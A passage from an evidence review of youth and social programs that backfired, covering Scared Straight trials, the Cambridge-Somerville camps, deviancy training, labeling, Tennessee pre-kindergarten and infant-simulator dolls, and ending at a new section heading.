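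A third explanation is labeling. Regular visits from a counselor might have led a boy and his neighbors to think something was wrong with him, and he might have started to behave accordingly. The organizers had tried to prevent this by including "average" boys. If it happened anyway, the harm should have appeared during adolescence, while the visits were going on, but the 1948 results again provide little evidence of that.

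#### The summer camps

The explanation that has attracted the most attention is that counselors sent a quarter of the treated boys to summer camps. *When interventions harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) drew on this study and one other experiment to argue that bringing high-risk adolescents together can make their behavior worse, because they encourage one another's delinquency. McCord compared the treated boys who had been to camp with their matches and concluded that the camps explained much of the harm. She thought the boys had spent a lot of time there with little supervision.

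The main objection is that counselors chose which boys went to camp. Gifford-Smith and colleagues, who included Dishion and McCord, acknowledged in 2005 that this could bias the comparison, because the control boys had not been selected in a similar way. Suppose the program, including the camps, has no effect, and 30% of the boys in each group turn out badly. Counselors send the quarter they are most worried about to camp, and 45% of these boys turn out badly. If the matching didn't pick up whatever worried the counselors, only 30% of the control boys matched to the campers will turn out badly. The camps will then seem to have raised the rate of bad outcomes by half.

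Researchers can check for this kind of selection by looking at the boys who stayed at home. In the example, only 25% of the treated boys who stayed at home turn out badly, compared with 30% of their matches, so the rest of the program appears to have helped. This apparent benefit cancels the apparent harm from camp, and the full groups show no difference. Selection for camp could therefore make the harm look more concentrated than it was, but it couldn't create the overall difference that McCord found between treated men and controls.

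The timing is a problem for this explanation too, since boys who learned delinquency from one another at camp should have gotten into more trouble as teenagers. But the early follow-ups could easily have missed an effect confined to a quarter of the group. In 1956, 12 more treated men than controls had been convicted of a serious crime. If the camps had caused all of that difference, they would have raised the conviction rate among the roughly 63 boys who attended by about 19 percentage points. Even an effect that large would not have made the difference between the full groups statistically significant.

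Length of treatment is also a weak test of whether the program caused the harm. A boy who stayed in the program longer received more of whatever did the harm, but he may also have had more problems or a more cooperative family. The coin toss determined which boys got a counselor, but not how long the counselor stayed or whether a boy went to camp.

Zane, Welsh and Zimmerman (2016), in *Examining the Iatrogenic Effects of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, reappraised the existing explanations for the harm almost forty years after McCord first reported it. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still counts support for the influence of delinquent peers among the study's main contributions, and says it drew policymakers' attention to programs that treat young people in groups. The camps are a plausible cause of some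 of the harm, but separating their effect from the counselors' choices would have required a second coin toss to decide which boys went.

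## Scared Straight and the retesting of programs called harmful

The case against the Cambridge-Somerville program rests on a single trial, but nine trials, each by a different team, have tested Scared Straight and similar prison visits for teenagers. These trials offer a rare chance to see whether other researchers still find harm when they repeat the experiment.

### The visits and the film

Inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison started the program in the 1970s. Teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, visited for about three hours while the inmates confronted them with the horrors of prison, including exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The visits were based on deterrence, the theory that people avoid crime if they expect likely and severe punishment. A visit might make prison seem worse, but it gave the teenagers no new reason to think they would be caught.

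A television documentary made the program famous in 1979. It reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, a success rate of 94%, but it had no control group. A later trial of the same program suggests how little the figure means. About 89% of the teenagers in that trial who did not visit the prison stayed out of trouble for six months. At a steady rate of offending, that is about 94% over three months, the same as in the film. (The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the exact match is partly luck.)

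The film won an Oscar, and more than 30 jurisdictions copied the program. A 1999 sequel reported that 10 of 12 participants had gone three months without an offense, again with no control group.

### Nine trials

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed every trial they could find that assigned young people to a prison visit or to no program, at random or by a close substitute such as odd and even file numbers. The nine trials, published between 1967 and 1992, involved 946 young people in eight American states. Seven reported the share of each group that reoffended.

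| Trial | Program | Young people | Reoffended, program group | Reoffended, control group | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | Two tours of a reformatory | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11–12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | Prison tour and session with inmates | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61–3.77) |
| Michigan, 1979 | Five-hour visit with taunting and a confrontation | 227 | Nearly equal | Nearly equal | 1.05 (0.54–2.07) |
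| Virginia, 1981 | Time in a cell, then a two-hour confrontation | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44–2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | Thirteen hours living as an inmate | 79 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57–3.83) |
| New Jersey, 1982 | Three-hour confrontation with inmates serving life | 81 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65–18.02) |
| California, 1983 | Three weekly visits with confrontations | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86–5.09) |

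The odds of reoffending are the number who reoffend divided by the number who don't. The odds ratio is the participants' odds divided by the controls' odds, so a ratio above 1 means that participants did worse. Going by the percentages, 19 of 46 participants and 4 of 35 controls reoffended in New Jersey, which gives an odds ratio of (19/27)/(4/31), or 5.45.

When Petrosino and colleagues combined the seven trials, the odds ratio for reoffending was 1.68, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 2.36. (Their chart shows 1.64, without explanation.) If 40% of a control group reoffends, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.68 gives odds of 1.12 for participants, which means about 53% of them would reoffend. The visits would then create about one extra offender for every eight teenagers who went. At the ends of the interval, 44% or 61% of participants would reoffend.

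This is unusual even among disappointing programs. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 reviews of programs for juvenile offenders and found that, on average, participants reoffended somewhat less than nonparticipants.

### Does the result hold up?

Only two of the seven trials found statistically significant harm on their own, and both have weaknesses. In New Jersey, several of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers broke the random assignment (Petrosino and colleagues say three in their text and six in their appendix). Half of the participants had a prior record, compared with 40% of controls. Among teenagers from agencies that followed the random assignment, 31% of participants and 17% of controls reoffended, a gap that wouldn't be significant even if all 81 teenagers in the trial had come from those agencies. In the full sample, four more reoffenders in the control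 group would have made the result nonsignificant.

The 1967 Michigan trial had better methods. Its researchers used a table of random numbers to assign the boys to groups, and the people who collected the data didn't know which boys had visited the reformatory. But the researchers published only a brief internal report, and nobody checked whether the two groups were similar at the start.

Petrosino and colleagues tested how much the result depended on weak trials. Without the New Jersey trial, the odds ratio fell to 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11). Without the 1979 Michigan trial, which had dropped teenagers who didn't turn up for their visit, it rose to 1.96 (1.25 to 3.08). With both trials removed, it was 1.68 again, with a wider interval of 1.10 to 2.58.

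A harsher test is to remove both of the significant trials, New Jersey and the first Michigan one. The other five give an odds ratio of about 1.35, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.96, so they don't establish harm by themselves. This test is biased against finding harm, because removing the worst results always makes a program look safer. But 1.35 may be closer to the truth than 1.68, since small trials reach significance only when they show a large effect. At 1.35, about 47% of participants would reoffend instead of 40%.

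The direction of the results is more persuasive than their size. All seven trials leaned towards harm at the first follow-up, which would happen about 1 time in 128 if the visits had no effect.

Including the two trials without usable reoffending rates probably wouldn't overturn the finding. In Mississippi, participants averaged 1.32 offenses in the first year and controls averaged 1.25. The Kansas researchers found no difference in official records, but they lost 40% of an already small sample. If both trials had found exactly no difference, with half of each group reoffending, the combined odds ratio would be about 1.45 and still statistically significant.

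Publication bias is also less of a worry than usual. Five of the nine reports were unpublished government documents or dissertations, and in Michigan and California the agencies reported bad results for their own programs. Closer surveillance is an unlikely explanation here, unlike for some gang programs, because a visit of a few hours doesn't lead to months of supervision. In Texas, however, participants had more offenses than controls in official records but admitted to fewer, and neither difference was significant.

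Evaluators of a program in Oklahoma argued that a two-hour visit too brief to turn someone away from crime is surely also too brief to turn someone towards it. This is a good reason to distrust the largest estimates, but it doesn't explain why the results of seven trials were in the same direction.

#### A later review

Petrosino and colleagues ended their search in December 2011. Their review also has a version from Cochrane, a network best known for reviews of medical treatments. The Cochrane version, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2022), is dated more than a decade later but relies on the same search and the same nine trials.

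Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, searched the literature up to October 2017 and found no study published after 1992. They nevertheless reached a different conclusion, finding no significant overall effect across 88 results from 13 studies, three of which were not randomized. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations in the programs' favor.

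That average mixes crime with attitudes and personality scores, on which participants often did better. For delinquency alone, the average was almost exactly zero. It leaned towards harm in the first six months (−0.27) and towards benefit afterwards (+0.17). Neither figure was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. Van der Put and colleagues suggest that benefits may take time to emerge.

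The later benefit depends heavily on two studies. Of the 17 results for delinquency after six months, six come from a Virginia study that had lost 41% of its sample by nine months and 55% by a year. The researchers found the remaining groups similar on selected characteristics, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Two more results come from a New Jersey study without random assignment. These eight results have a simple average of 0.66, while the other nine average −0.11. So the evidence that the harm later turns into benefit is weak, although few of the trials followed anyone long enough to show that the harm lasts.

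The review is more useful on attitudes, finding that participants came away with less favorable attitudes to crime, by 0.46 standard deviations. But in California, where participants did better than controls on all eight attitude measures, 81% of them were arrested within a year, compared with 67% of controls. Anyone who measured only the teenagers' attitudes after the visit would have concluded that the program was working.

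Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original film, objects that the trials are out of date because the programs have changed. Petrosino and colleagues reply that the results didn't improve between 1967 and 1983, but that is not evidence about programs designed since. The variety among the visits is more relevant, since they ranged from shouting matches to a plain tour, and the tour had one of the worst results. Van der Put and colleagues also found no sign that confrontation or any other component made a difference, though they had too few studies to detect one reliably. Nobody has shown that a gentler visit is harmless, though it might be.

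### Why the visits continued

According to Petrosino and colleagues, when the California trial produced bad results, officials ended the evaluation and kept the program. In 2003, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of crime. In 2011, Shapiro's new series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, began on A&E and became the network's most popular show ever.

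The people running a visit are unlikely to notice the harm. If 53 of 100 participants reoffend, the other 47 still look like successes, and about 40 of the 53 would have reoffended anyway. Parents, teachers and inmates are often enthusiastic. In Illinois, the parents and teachers surveyed unanimously supported the program, although participants had slightly more contact with the police than controls did. The visits are also cheap (one in Maryland cost less than a dollar per teenager), and they give prisoners a way to feel useful. Georgia CJCC, a state criminal justice agency, adds that the programs appealed to an "intuitive sense" that fear would keep young people out of crime, which is the kind of intuition Forrester warned about.

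The US Justice Department came out against the programs in January 2011, soon after the series began. In the newspaper article *Scary—and Ineffective*, two senior officials, Robinson and Slowikowski, wrote that the department discouraged funding for the programs and that states running them could lose federal money. They cited an early version of Petrosino's review as showing that participants were "up to 28 percent" more likely to offend. This figure understates the worst results, because the review measured the gap in percentage points. In the first Michigan trial, a gap of 26 points meant that participants were about two and a half times as likely to reoffend.

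*Justice Department Discourages the Use of "Scared Straight" Programs*, from the department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), explains that federal law restricts contact between young people in the court system and adult inmates, so the visits may be illegal as well as harmful. Maryland and California, two of the three states in the series, suspended their programs that month.

Other programs carried on without federal support. Prison Legal News' *Scared Straight Programs Remain Popular Among Parents Despite Warnings* describes an organizer who knew he couldn't get federal or state funding but still ran jail tours and counseling for parents who had lost control of their children. Prison Legal News' *Scared Straight Programs Are Counterproductive* reports that many similar programs still existed and that the television series had encouraged them. Prison staff have told Petrosino and colleagues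 that the research doesn't apply to their own version. Parents have also written to ask how to enroll a child, apparently after finding the review online without reading it.

### Other treatments called harmful

*Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (Lilienfeld, 2007) also lists Scared Straight among psychological treatments that may hurt people. Lilienfeld drew up this well-known list from his own reading of the research. It includes boot camps for badly behaved teenagers, some grief counseling, and DARE, in which uniformed police officers teach schoolchildren about the dangers of drugs. It also includes critical incident stress debriefing, a group session held soon after a traumatic event, often for paramedics or firefighters.

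In 2021, a team led from the University of Kansas checked how well the evidence supported these labels. Williams, Botanov and colleagues, in *Potentially harmful therapies*, collected more than 70 randomized trials and over 500 statistical tests from them, and asked four questions about each treatment:

- Did the researchers report their statistics correctly? A reader can often recalculate a p-value from the other numbers in a report and see whether it matches.
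- Did the studies have enough power to detect a plausible effect?
- Were there too many significant results? If a set of studies has 30% power and 70% of them report significant effects, some disappointing results have probably gone missing.
- How strongly did the data favor a real effect over no effect? The team used a Bayesian index, which compares how well each possibility predicts the data. A result that is only just significant may favor a real effect only weakly.

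These questions concern the credibility of the evidence, so passing or failing them doesn't establish whether a treatment is effective or harmful. The team reached quite different verdicts on the five treatments.

| Treatment | Verdict of Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Scared Straight | Probably harmful |
| Critical incident stress debriefing | Probably harmful |
| DARE | Harm unlikely, but no good evidence of benefit |
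| Grief counseling | Harm unlikely, and it may help |
| Boot camps | Too little data to judge |

The team found very few errors in the statistics, but fewer than 20% of the tests came with enough information to check. In their Scientific American article, *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful*, they also warn that most trials compared a treatment with no treatment, which is an easy standard to beat, though it is the right comparison for detecting backfire.

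University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* quotes the team as saying that the harm from the two programs judged harmful could be substantial "under pessimistic effect selection", which means relying on the less favorable results in each study. This shows how bad the harm could be and is not a best estimate. The reassessment of Scared Straight also can't count as a new replication, because researchers have published no new trials for it to include.

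DARE's record is closer to Rossi's iron law than to backfire. It cost millions of dollars and took up class time that schools could have used for something else, but pupils probably ended up much as they would have without it.

Williams and colleagues based their verdict on boot camps only on randomized trials. Boot camps did poorly in Welsh and Rocque's tally, but none of the harmful boot camp results there came from a randomized trial. The evidence that boot camps do harm therefore comes mainly from nonrandomized comparisons.

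### Harm found more than once

If harm counts as confirmed when at least two randomized trials by separate teams find it significant, Scared Straight is the only program covered here that clearly qualifies, and one of its two trials is the flawed one in New Jersey. Debriefing probably qualifies too. Williams and colleagues judged its harms fairly consistent across trials, but their published summaries don't give the number of individual trials that found significant harm. The anti-bullying program in Texas and the Cambridge-Somerville program each have one trial that found harm, and the three adverse evaluations of Spergel's gang program may not be independent.

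The one or two confirmed cases aren't an estimate of how many programs do harm, because confirming harm takes several trials, and once a program looks dangerous there are good reasons not to run another. Petrosino and colleagues note that a government agency would find it hard to justify spending scarce research money on a program that most experts consider useless or worse. Scared Straight was an exception because it spread so quickly that six states published trials of their own versions between 1979 and 1983. A less popular program with the same effect would probably have disappeared after one bad result, or without any.

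## How a program makes the problem worse

Researchers know more about whether Scared Straight does harm than about why. The cause matters because a new program has no track record, so anyone planning one can only ask whether it works the same way as programs that backfired. Four causes have enough evidence to assess: peers who reward bad behavior, official labels, the loss of something better, and lessons that make a problem more noticeable or appealing.

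### Peers who reward bad behavior

When friends laugh at a teenager's boasts about stealing, they may encourage him to do something worse. Psychologists call this deviancy training. Researchers in Oregon videotaped 206 boys talking with their peers and recorded how the peers reacted to talk of breaking rules. Andrews (2000), in *Preventing Delinquency through Effective Parent Training and Adult Support*, reports that boys who had never smoked, drunk or used marijuana at 13 or 14 were more likely to start within two years if their friends rewarded such talk. Boys choose their friends, so this doesn't prove that their friends' reactions caused them to start. But if they did, a program could cause harm by bringing together troubled teenagers who would otherwise not have met.

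The best-known evidence that a program can make a problem worse comes from the Adolescent Transitions Program, which tried to prevent drug use and delinquency among 11- to 14-year-olds whose parents reported at least four risk factors. In *Preventing escalation in problem behaviors with high risk young adolescents*, Dishion and Andrews (1995) describe randomly assigning 119 families to a group for parents, a group for teenagers, both groups, or written and video materials to use at home. They also recruited 39 families, without random assignment, as a second control group. The teenagers' groups met weekly for 12 weeks to practice setting goals, solving problems and supporting one another's good behavior.

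Families in the groups had less conflict at the end of the program, but a year later teachers reported worse behavior among teenagers who had attended the teenagers' group. Jill Schlabig Williams (2003) wrote in the newsletter of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse that, after three years, teenagers who had met in groups reported twice as much tobacco use as the others, and their teachers reported 75% more delinquency. Dishion told her that his team had "hypothesized the opposite of what we found". He, McCord and Poulin combined this trial with the evidence on the Cambridge-Somerville summer camps in *When interventions harm* to warn against grouping high-risk teenagers.

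Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, think the evidence is much weaker than this. The original researchers formed the hypothesis of harm after seeing the data, and several of the results only approached statistical significance. Parents reported no significant increase in problem behavior in any group after a year. Breath tests for carbon monoxide, which don't depend on a teenager's honesty, suggested more smoking, but the difference was not significant (Williams's article says the tests confirmed the self-reports). The parents' group also had little effect, although training of this kind usually works, and Weiss and colleagues wonder whether something was wrong with the control groups. Published accounts also differ on which teenagers were smoking more after a year. Andrews says it was those whose parents had no group of their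 own, while Weiss and colleagues, using figures from Dishion, report a significant difference only for those whose parents had one.

With about 30 families in each randomized group, a difference between two groups had to reach about half a standard deviation to be significant. The significant differences therefore probably exaggerate the harm. The trial is a good reason to look for harm in similar groups, but it doesn't show how large the harm is.

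#### Do a few hours matter?

Weiss and colleagues also doubt that group sessions can add much to the influence peers have outside them. If each of the 12 sessions lasted 90 minutes, the total was 18 hours. Adolescents spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, or about 450 hours over 12 weeks, and teenagers at risk of delinquency probably already spend much of that time with delinquent friends.

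This argument is weaker for teenagers who don't yet have delinquent friends. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston (2001) found that the groups had the worst effects on participants who were not very delinquent at the start. Weiss and colleagues accept that the most vulnerable teenagers would be those whom ordinary classmates have rejected but who haven't yet joined a delinquent crowd, since treatment could introduce them to friends they keep afterwards. The two sides therefore agree on whom a group is most likely to harm, but not on how often it introduces a teenager to friends he wouldn't have made anyway.

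Weiss and colleagues pooled 66 studies of treatments for conduct problems. Treatments with a peer group had an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for those without one. Estimates for the peer-group treatments also pointed towards harm less often, in 8% of cases compared with 12%. Seventeen of 18 tests for signs of harm from grouping found no support for it.

This is good evidence that group treatment does not usually backfire. It is weaker evidence that it never does, because many of the 17 tests were not statistically significant, and one of the most relevant compared only 11 treatments of delinquent or aggressive 10- to 14-year-olds with the rest. Those 11 had a smaller average benefit (0.52 against 0.79), though the difference could be due to chance. Most of the group treatments used structured behavioral methods, so they provide little evidence about youth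 clubs where teenagers mostly talk. Weiss and colleagues also found signs that studies with disappointing results were missing.

*Iatrogenic effect of juvenile justice* (Gatti, Tremblay and Vitaro, 2009) cites a meta-analysis in which 42% of preventive programs delivered in groups had adverse effects. If "adverse" means only that the estimate was below zero, about 50% of programs with no effect would also be counted as adverse, so the 42% would not by itself show that group programs cause harm.

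A fairer test keeps the treatment the same and varies only the grouping. *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* describes a trial in which Lochman and colleagues randomly assigned aggressive children to the Coping Power program, either in groups or individually. Children in both formats improved over the following year, but teachers reported more improvement among those treated individually. Grouping seems to have reduced the benefit without reversing it. These children were about 10, however, and Dishion's team thought grouping was riskier in early adolescence. An American high school program that put at-risk students in a class together had worse results. Six months afterwards, evaluators found only negative effects, including lower grades, more anger and friends who took more risks.

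#### What happens in the room

*Structure and deviancy training in after-school programs* (Rorie, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2011) studied deviancy training as it happened. Observers made 398 observations of after-school activities at five American middle schools and recorded behavior in nearly 2,900 five-minute intervals. They saw violence, including threats and play-fighting, in about 22% of the intervals. They scored each reaction from 1 (rewarding) to 3 (disapproving). Peers' reactions to violence averaged 1.3, so they mostly encouraged it. The adults in charge mostly ignored it, with an average of 2.15.

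As expectations about what students should be doing in an activity went from ambiguous to very clear, the estimated chance of violent behavior in a five-minute interval fell from 10% to 7%. But the chance of violent talk rose from 10% to 17%, so structure may have turned some fights into threats. Comparing intervals within the same activity rules out rougher children choosing looser activities as an explanation. It can't establish which came first, because a fight can also make an orderly session fall apart.

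The observations don't rule out Weiss and colleagues' main objection, because nobody watched the same children on an ordinary afternoon without the program. Their friends might have rewarded threats just as often on a street corner, with no adult nearby. Gottfredson (2010) adds in *Deviancy training* that some of the most effective group leaders responded positively when students spoke in favor of risky or illegal behavior. In the programs where this happened, participants were more likely than controls to think such behavior was common and acceptable among their peers.

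Staff can watch for this mechanism within weeks of a program's start. In the Adolescent Transitions Program, self-reported smoking was already higher at the end of the 12 weeks, while measures of family conflict looked good. The researchers had taped every session, and later found that conversations before and after sessions and during breaks had undone some of the program's benefits. An evaluator who reviewed the tapes in the third week could have shortened the breaks or stopped the teenagers' groups. Youth Today, a trade publication, reports that people have since applied the theory more broadly than intended. Dishion told Williams that he didn't want to make a blanket statement against groups.

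### Labels and official processing

A program has to identify the people it is meant to help, and identifying them may do harm. According to labeling theory, a boy whom the authorities treat as a delinquent comes to see himself as one. Teachers and employers also become wary of him, and he starts spending time with others who have the same reputation. Labeling theorists also argue that the authorities pick out poor and otherwise disadvantaged children more often than other children who behave the same way.

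Gatti and colleagues could not test this theory directly, but they examined which of 779 boys from poor areas of Montreal ended up in juvenile court and which later had adult criminal records. The boys reported their own offenses every year from age 10 to 17, and the researchers checked their court records up to age 25. Among boys who reported similar levels of delinquency at ages 10 to 12, those who were poor, impulsive, loosely supervised or had a badly behaved best friend were more likely to end up in juvenile court. Boys who ended up there were far more likely to have an adult criminal record. The published correlations imply that about 59% of them did, compared with about 11% of the other boys.

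Time's *Why Juvenile Detention Makes Teens Worse* reports that boys who entered the system were nearly seven times as likely to be arrested as adults as boys with similar histories, and that those sent to juvenile prison were 37 times as likely. Both figures are almost certainly odds ratios. The second can't be a ratio of probabilities, because if 11% of the other boys had a record, a boy who was certain to get one would be only about nine times as likely. An odds ratio of seven would raise 11% to about 45%. The estimate for juvenile prison is based on only 29 boys.

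The main doubt is whether the boys who went to court resembled those who didn't. Gatti and colleagues adjusted for self-reported offenses, but a questionnaire about how often a boy has stolen won't capture everything a judge knows about a particular robbery. If the boys who went to court had committed the worst offenses, they would have had more adult convictions even if the courts had left them alone. The police may also be more likely to catch a boy they already know.

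Experiments avoid the first problem. Gatti and colleagues describe one by Malcolm Klein that randomly assigned arrested youths to juvenile court, a social service agency or release. The released youths had the best official records afterwards. Petrosino and colleagues later reviewed 29 controlled experiments on formal processing, involving about 7,300 young people. They found no evidence that it reduced later crime, and the results leaned towards an increase. These experiments are much better evidence than the Montreal study, though they found far smaller effects. Some of the young people diverted from court received counseling or other services, so part of the gap may exist because those services helped them, rather than because court harmed the others.

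The effect of a label is harder to isolate when the label comes with help. Gottfredson took 1,161 students whom schools in Charleston, South Carolina, considered at risk and randomly assigned half of them to individual tutoring and counseling. Among twelfth graders, 76% of those assigned to the help graduated, compared with 42% of controls. But the students assigned to the help also reported more drug involvement, the only significant difference on seven measures of problem behavior. If the program had no effect on behavior and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significantly harmful result would be about 16%.

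The increase in drug use was largest in one school, where 30% of selected students withdrew, compared with 17% of controls. Staff there couldn't explain the principles the program was supposed to follow and seem to have relied on their own ideas, so untrained help may have done the damage rather than the label. Either way, asking staff to explain the program's reasoning takes an afternoon and might have identified the school as a problem.

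The results of a London program to reduce exclusions from school are also easy to misread. *London Education and Inclusion Project (LEIP)* reports that pupils who attended some of the sessions, but no more than 75%, were more likely than controls to say they had been excluded. Pupils who attended more sessions, or none, did about the same as controls. Excluded pupils can't attend sessions at school, so exclusion may have caused the poor attendance, rather than a partial dose of the program causing exclusion.

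Confidential interviews can help researchers tell whether participants are offending more or just being watched more closely. They are also the best early check on labeling. If participants start to describe themselves as troublemakers, or lose friends who stay out of trouble, the label may be changing their behavior.

### Displacing something better

Every program takes up time that people would have spent some other way, so it can leave them worse off even if nothing in the program is harmful. If a preschool would add 3 points to a child's later test scores compared with no stimulation at all, and the care the child would otherwise get would add 5, the preschool's net impact is a loss of 2 points.

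Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program for poor children may have left them worse off. Some schools had more applicants than places, so they made offers by lottery. Durkin and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 applicants through sixth grade. Children who attended were ahead at the end of the pre-kindergarten year, but the controls, who had not been offered a place, soon caught up. From third grade on, the children assigned to the program had lower test scores than the controls, and the gap was largest in sixth grade. They also had more disciplinary offenses and were more likely to receive special education.

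Forrester's third claim is that policies which help in the short run tend to do harm later, and few trials fit it as well as this one. If the evaluation had ended after a year, the program would have looked successful.

The trial is large and randomized, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, has argued that the classrooms spent too much time on basic skills, waiting in line and controlling behavior, and too little on play and conversation. Most of the control children stayed at home with a parent, relative or sitter, and others went to Head Start or private centers. If those settings gave children more attention, the program replaced better care. But the control children weren't randomly assigned to a type of care, so the trial can't isolate that effect. Later schools could also have contributed, for example by repeating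 what the children had already learned.

Critics reply that Tennessee ran a weak program and that its results don't apply to better ones. Evidence from Boston's public preschools supports them. A study of Boston's admission lotteries found no detectable effect on state test scores, but children who got places were more likely to go to college and had fewer disciplinary problems. This is a good reason to doubt that preschool backfires in general. It doesn't change the results for Tennessee's program, which met most of the usual standards on paper, such as trained teachers and limits on class size.

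Before opening any classrooms, a state could look for displacement by finding out where eligible children currently spend their days. Once the program began, observers could record how much conversation and play children had in each setting. Early tests of letters and numbers would be a poor warning of harm, because the Tennessee children were ahead in those skills at first.

### Making the problem more noticeable or appealing

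Some programs try to prevent a behavior by letting people experience its consequences. In Western Australia, girls of 13 to 15 took home a doll that cried until they fed, changed or comforted it. The schools hoped that a weekend of broken sleep would discourage the girls from having a baby young. Brinkman and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 57 schools to run the program or teach the usual health lessons, then used hospital and abortion clinic records to follow the girls until they were 20.

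| Outcome by age 20 | Program group (1,267 girls) | Control group (1,567 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one birth | 97 (8%) | 67 (4%) |
| Abortion, no birth | 113 (9%) | 101 (6%) |
| Any recorded pregnancy | 210 (17%) | 168 (11%) |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, girls in the program were 36% more likely to become pregnant, with a 95% interval from 10% to 67%. The program backfired in the strict sense. The pregnancy data came from medical records, which are hard to bias through closer observation or a change in how honestly girls answer questions.

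Without the adjustment, the increase would have been about 55%, so the groups weren't perfectly matched. The researchers randomized schools, but girls and their parents could decline to take part. If girls who were already curious about motherhood were more likely to sign up for the dolls, that could explain part of the remaining difference.

The dolls might have made motherhood more attractive, since a girl who looks after one gets attention from friends and family, and succeeding for a weekend may convince her that she could cope with a real baby. The trial didn't test this explanation. It would have been easy to check by asking girls, before and after the weekend, when they wanted children and how hard they expected motherhood to be. If girls came back more confident and more interested, the school would have had a warning years before the first births.

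Mental health lessons in schools raise a similar worry, though the likely harms are smaller. Teaching pupils to notice distress could help them get support, or could lead them to dwell on ordinary sadness and treat it as an illness. The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews call the second possibility prevalence inflation. In the British MYRIAD trial, published in 2022, more than 80 schools taught either mindfulness or their usual lessons on social and emotional skills to over 8,000 pupils. Mindfulness had no overall benefit, and a further analysis suggested it was slightly worse for pupils who already had symptoms. In Australia, Harvey and colleagues (2023) tested eight lessons on managing emotions with about 1,000 teenagers. Immediately afterwards, participants reported more depression and anxiety than pupils in ordinary classes. Most of the differences had disappeared six months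 later, but participants still reported worse relationships with their parents.

Pupils reported these outcomes themselves, and a lesson on recognizing anxiety may make them more likely to report it without making them more anxious. Data on attendance and sleep, and ratings by people who don't know which lessons a pupil received, would help to show whether anxiety rose or only the reporting of it. Better reporting of symptoms less easily explains the worse relationships with parents.

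### Dark logic models

Before a trial, evaluators often draw a logic model, a diagram of how a program's activities should lead to its intended results. In 2015, a group of public health researchers proposed also drawing a "dark logic model" of how the same activities could do harm. The group included an evaluator of the Young People's Development Programme, an English scheme meant to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school.

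The program provided extra education, mentoring, arts and sports to 13- to 15-year-olds whom professionals considered at risk. Evaluators compared 1,637 participants at 27 sites with 1,087 young people at 27 similar sites. After adjustment, they found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls in the program as among comparison girls, and more than twice as much truancy. The sites weren't randomized and many participants dropped out of the study, so the size of the difference is doubtful. The evaluators concluded that the program was at best ineffective and probably harmful. They thought of possible causes only afterwards, when it was too late to collect the data to test them.

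The proposal recommends three ways to find possible harms before a program starts, and applies each to the youth scheme in retrospect.

- Think through how staff and participants will respond to the rules. The government set targets for recruiting and keeping participants but paid less attention to what the sites delivered. Some sites met the targets by taking pupils whom schools sent on day release. Those pupils missed ordinary lessons, and being sent away may have made them feel like delinquents.
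- Compare the program with similar ones that worked or did harm. A successful American program on which the designers could draw did not select teenagers for their risky behavior, whereas the English scheme did. Other programs that selected teenagers in this way had run into labeling and deviancy training.
- Ask the people who will run it. Local managers could have told the evaluators that staff were anxious about recruitment, and that many saw the scheme mainly as a way to pay for work they already did.

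Evaluators then need to measure each suspected harm. For the youth scheme, they could have recorded how many lessons pupils missed, whether pupils felt labeled and how many new friends pupils made through the program. They could then have checked whether pregnancies were more common at the sites where these things happened most.

Evaluators rarely planned to investigate how programs cause harm. The group checked 43 study plans that Britain's main funder of public health evaluations had supported since 2010. Fourteen didn't mention harm, and 17 would have detected it only if the intended outcomes got worse. The other 12 included checks for additional harms, but only one included an investigation of how the harms came about.

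### Could anyone have predicted the harm?

The cases here only partly fit Forrester's view that people usually can't foresee how a social system will respond because the real causes lie far from the symptoms. Nineteenth-century reformers already called juvenile prisons schools of crime, sociologists had described labeling by 1938, and by 1975 researchers had raised concerns about grouping delinquents together, two decades before the Adolescent Transitions trial. It is also easy to imagine a teenager enjoying looking after a doll. The Tennessee result was more surprising, because researchers were used to preschool gains fading but not to participants falling behind.

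A group can teach a boy self-control and also introduce him to a thief, and people couldn't predict which effect would be stronger. Dishion's team knew a lot about bad influences among friends and still expected peer pressure to work in the program's favor. Someone who used the theory of deviancy training to predict the results of Weiss and colleagues' 66 studies would have made the opposite mistake and expected far more harm from groups than there was.

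A dark logic model has the same limitation, because a thoughtful critic can find a route to harm in almost anything. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 programs do serious harm, and that the exercise raises plausible concerns about 40 of those and 380 of the other 950. Fewer than one in ten of the programs that raised concerns would be seriously harmful. Canceling all 420 would prevent most of the harm, but it would also end 380 programs that were harmless or useful. Measuring the suspected harm in all 420 would sacrifice much less and would let an agency stop the harmful ones early.

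The youth scheme doesn't test how well the method predicts harm, because the group built its model after learning what had gone wrong. To test the method, evaluators would have to publish their dark logic models before their trials began, with a probability for each harm, and then compare the forecasts with the results.

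## Harm that a trial of individuals cannot see

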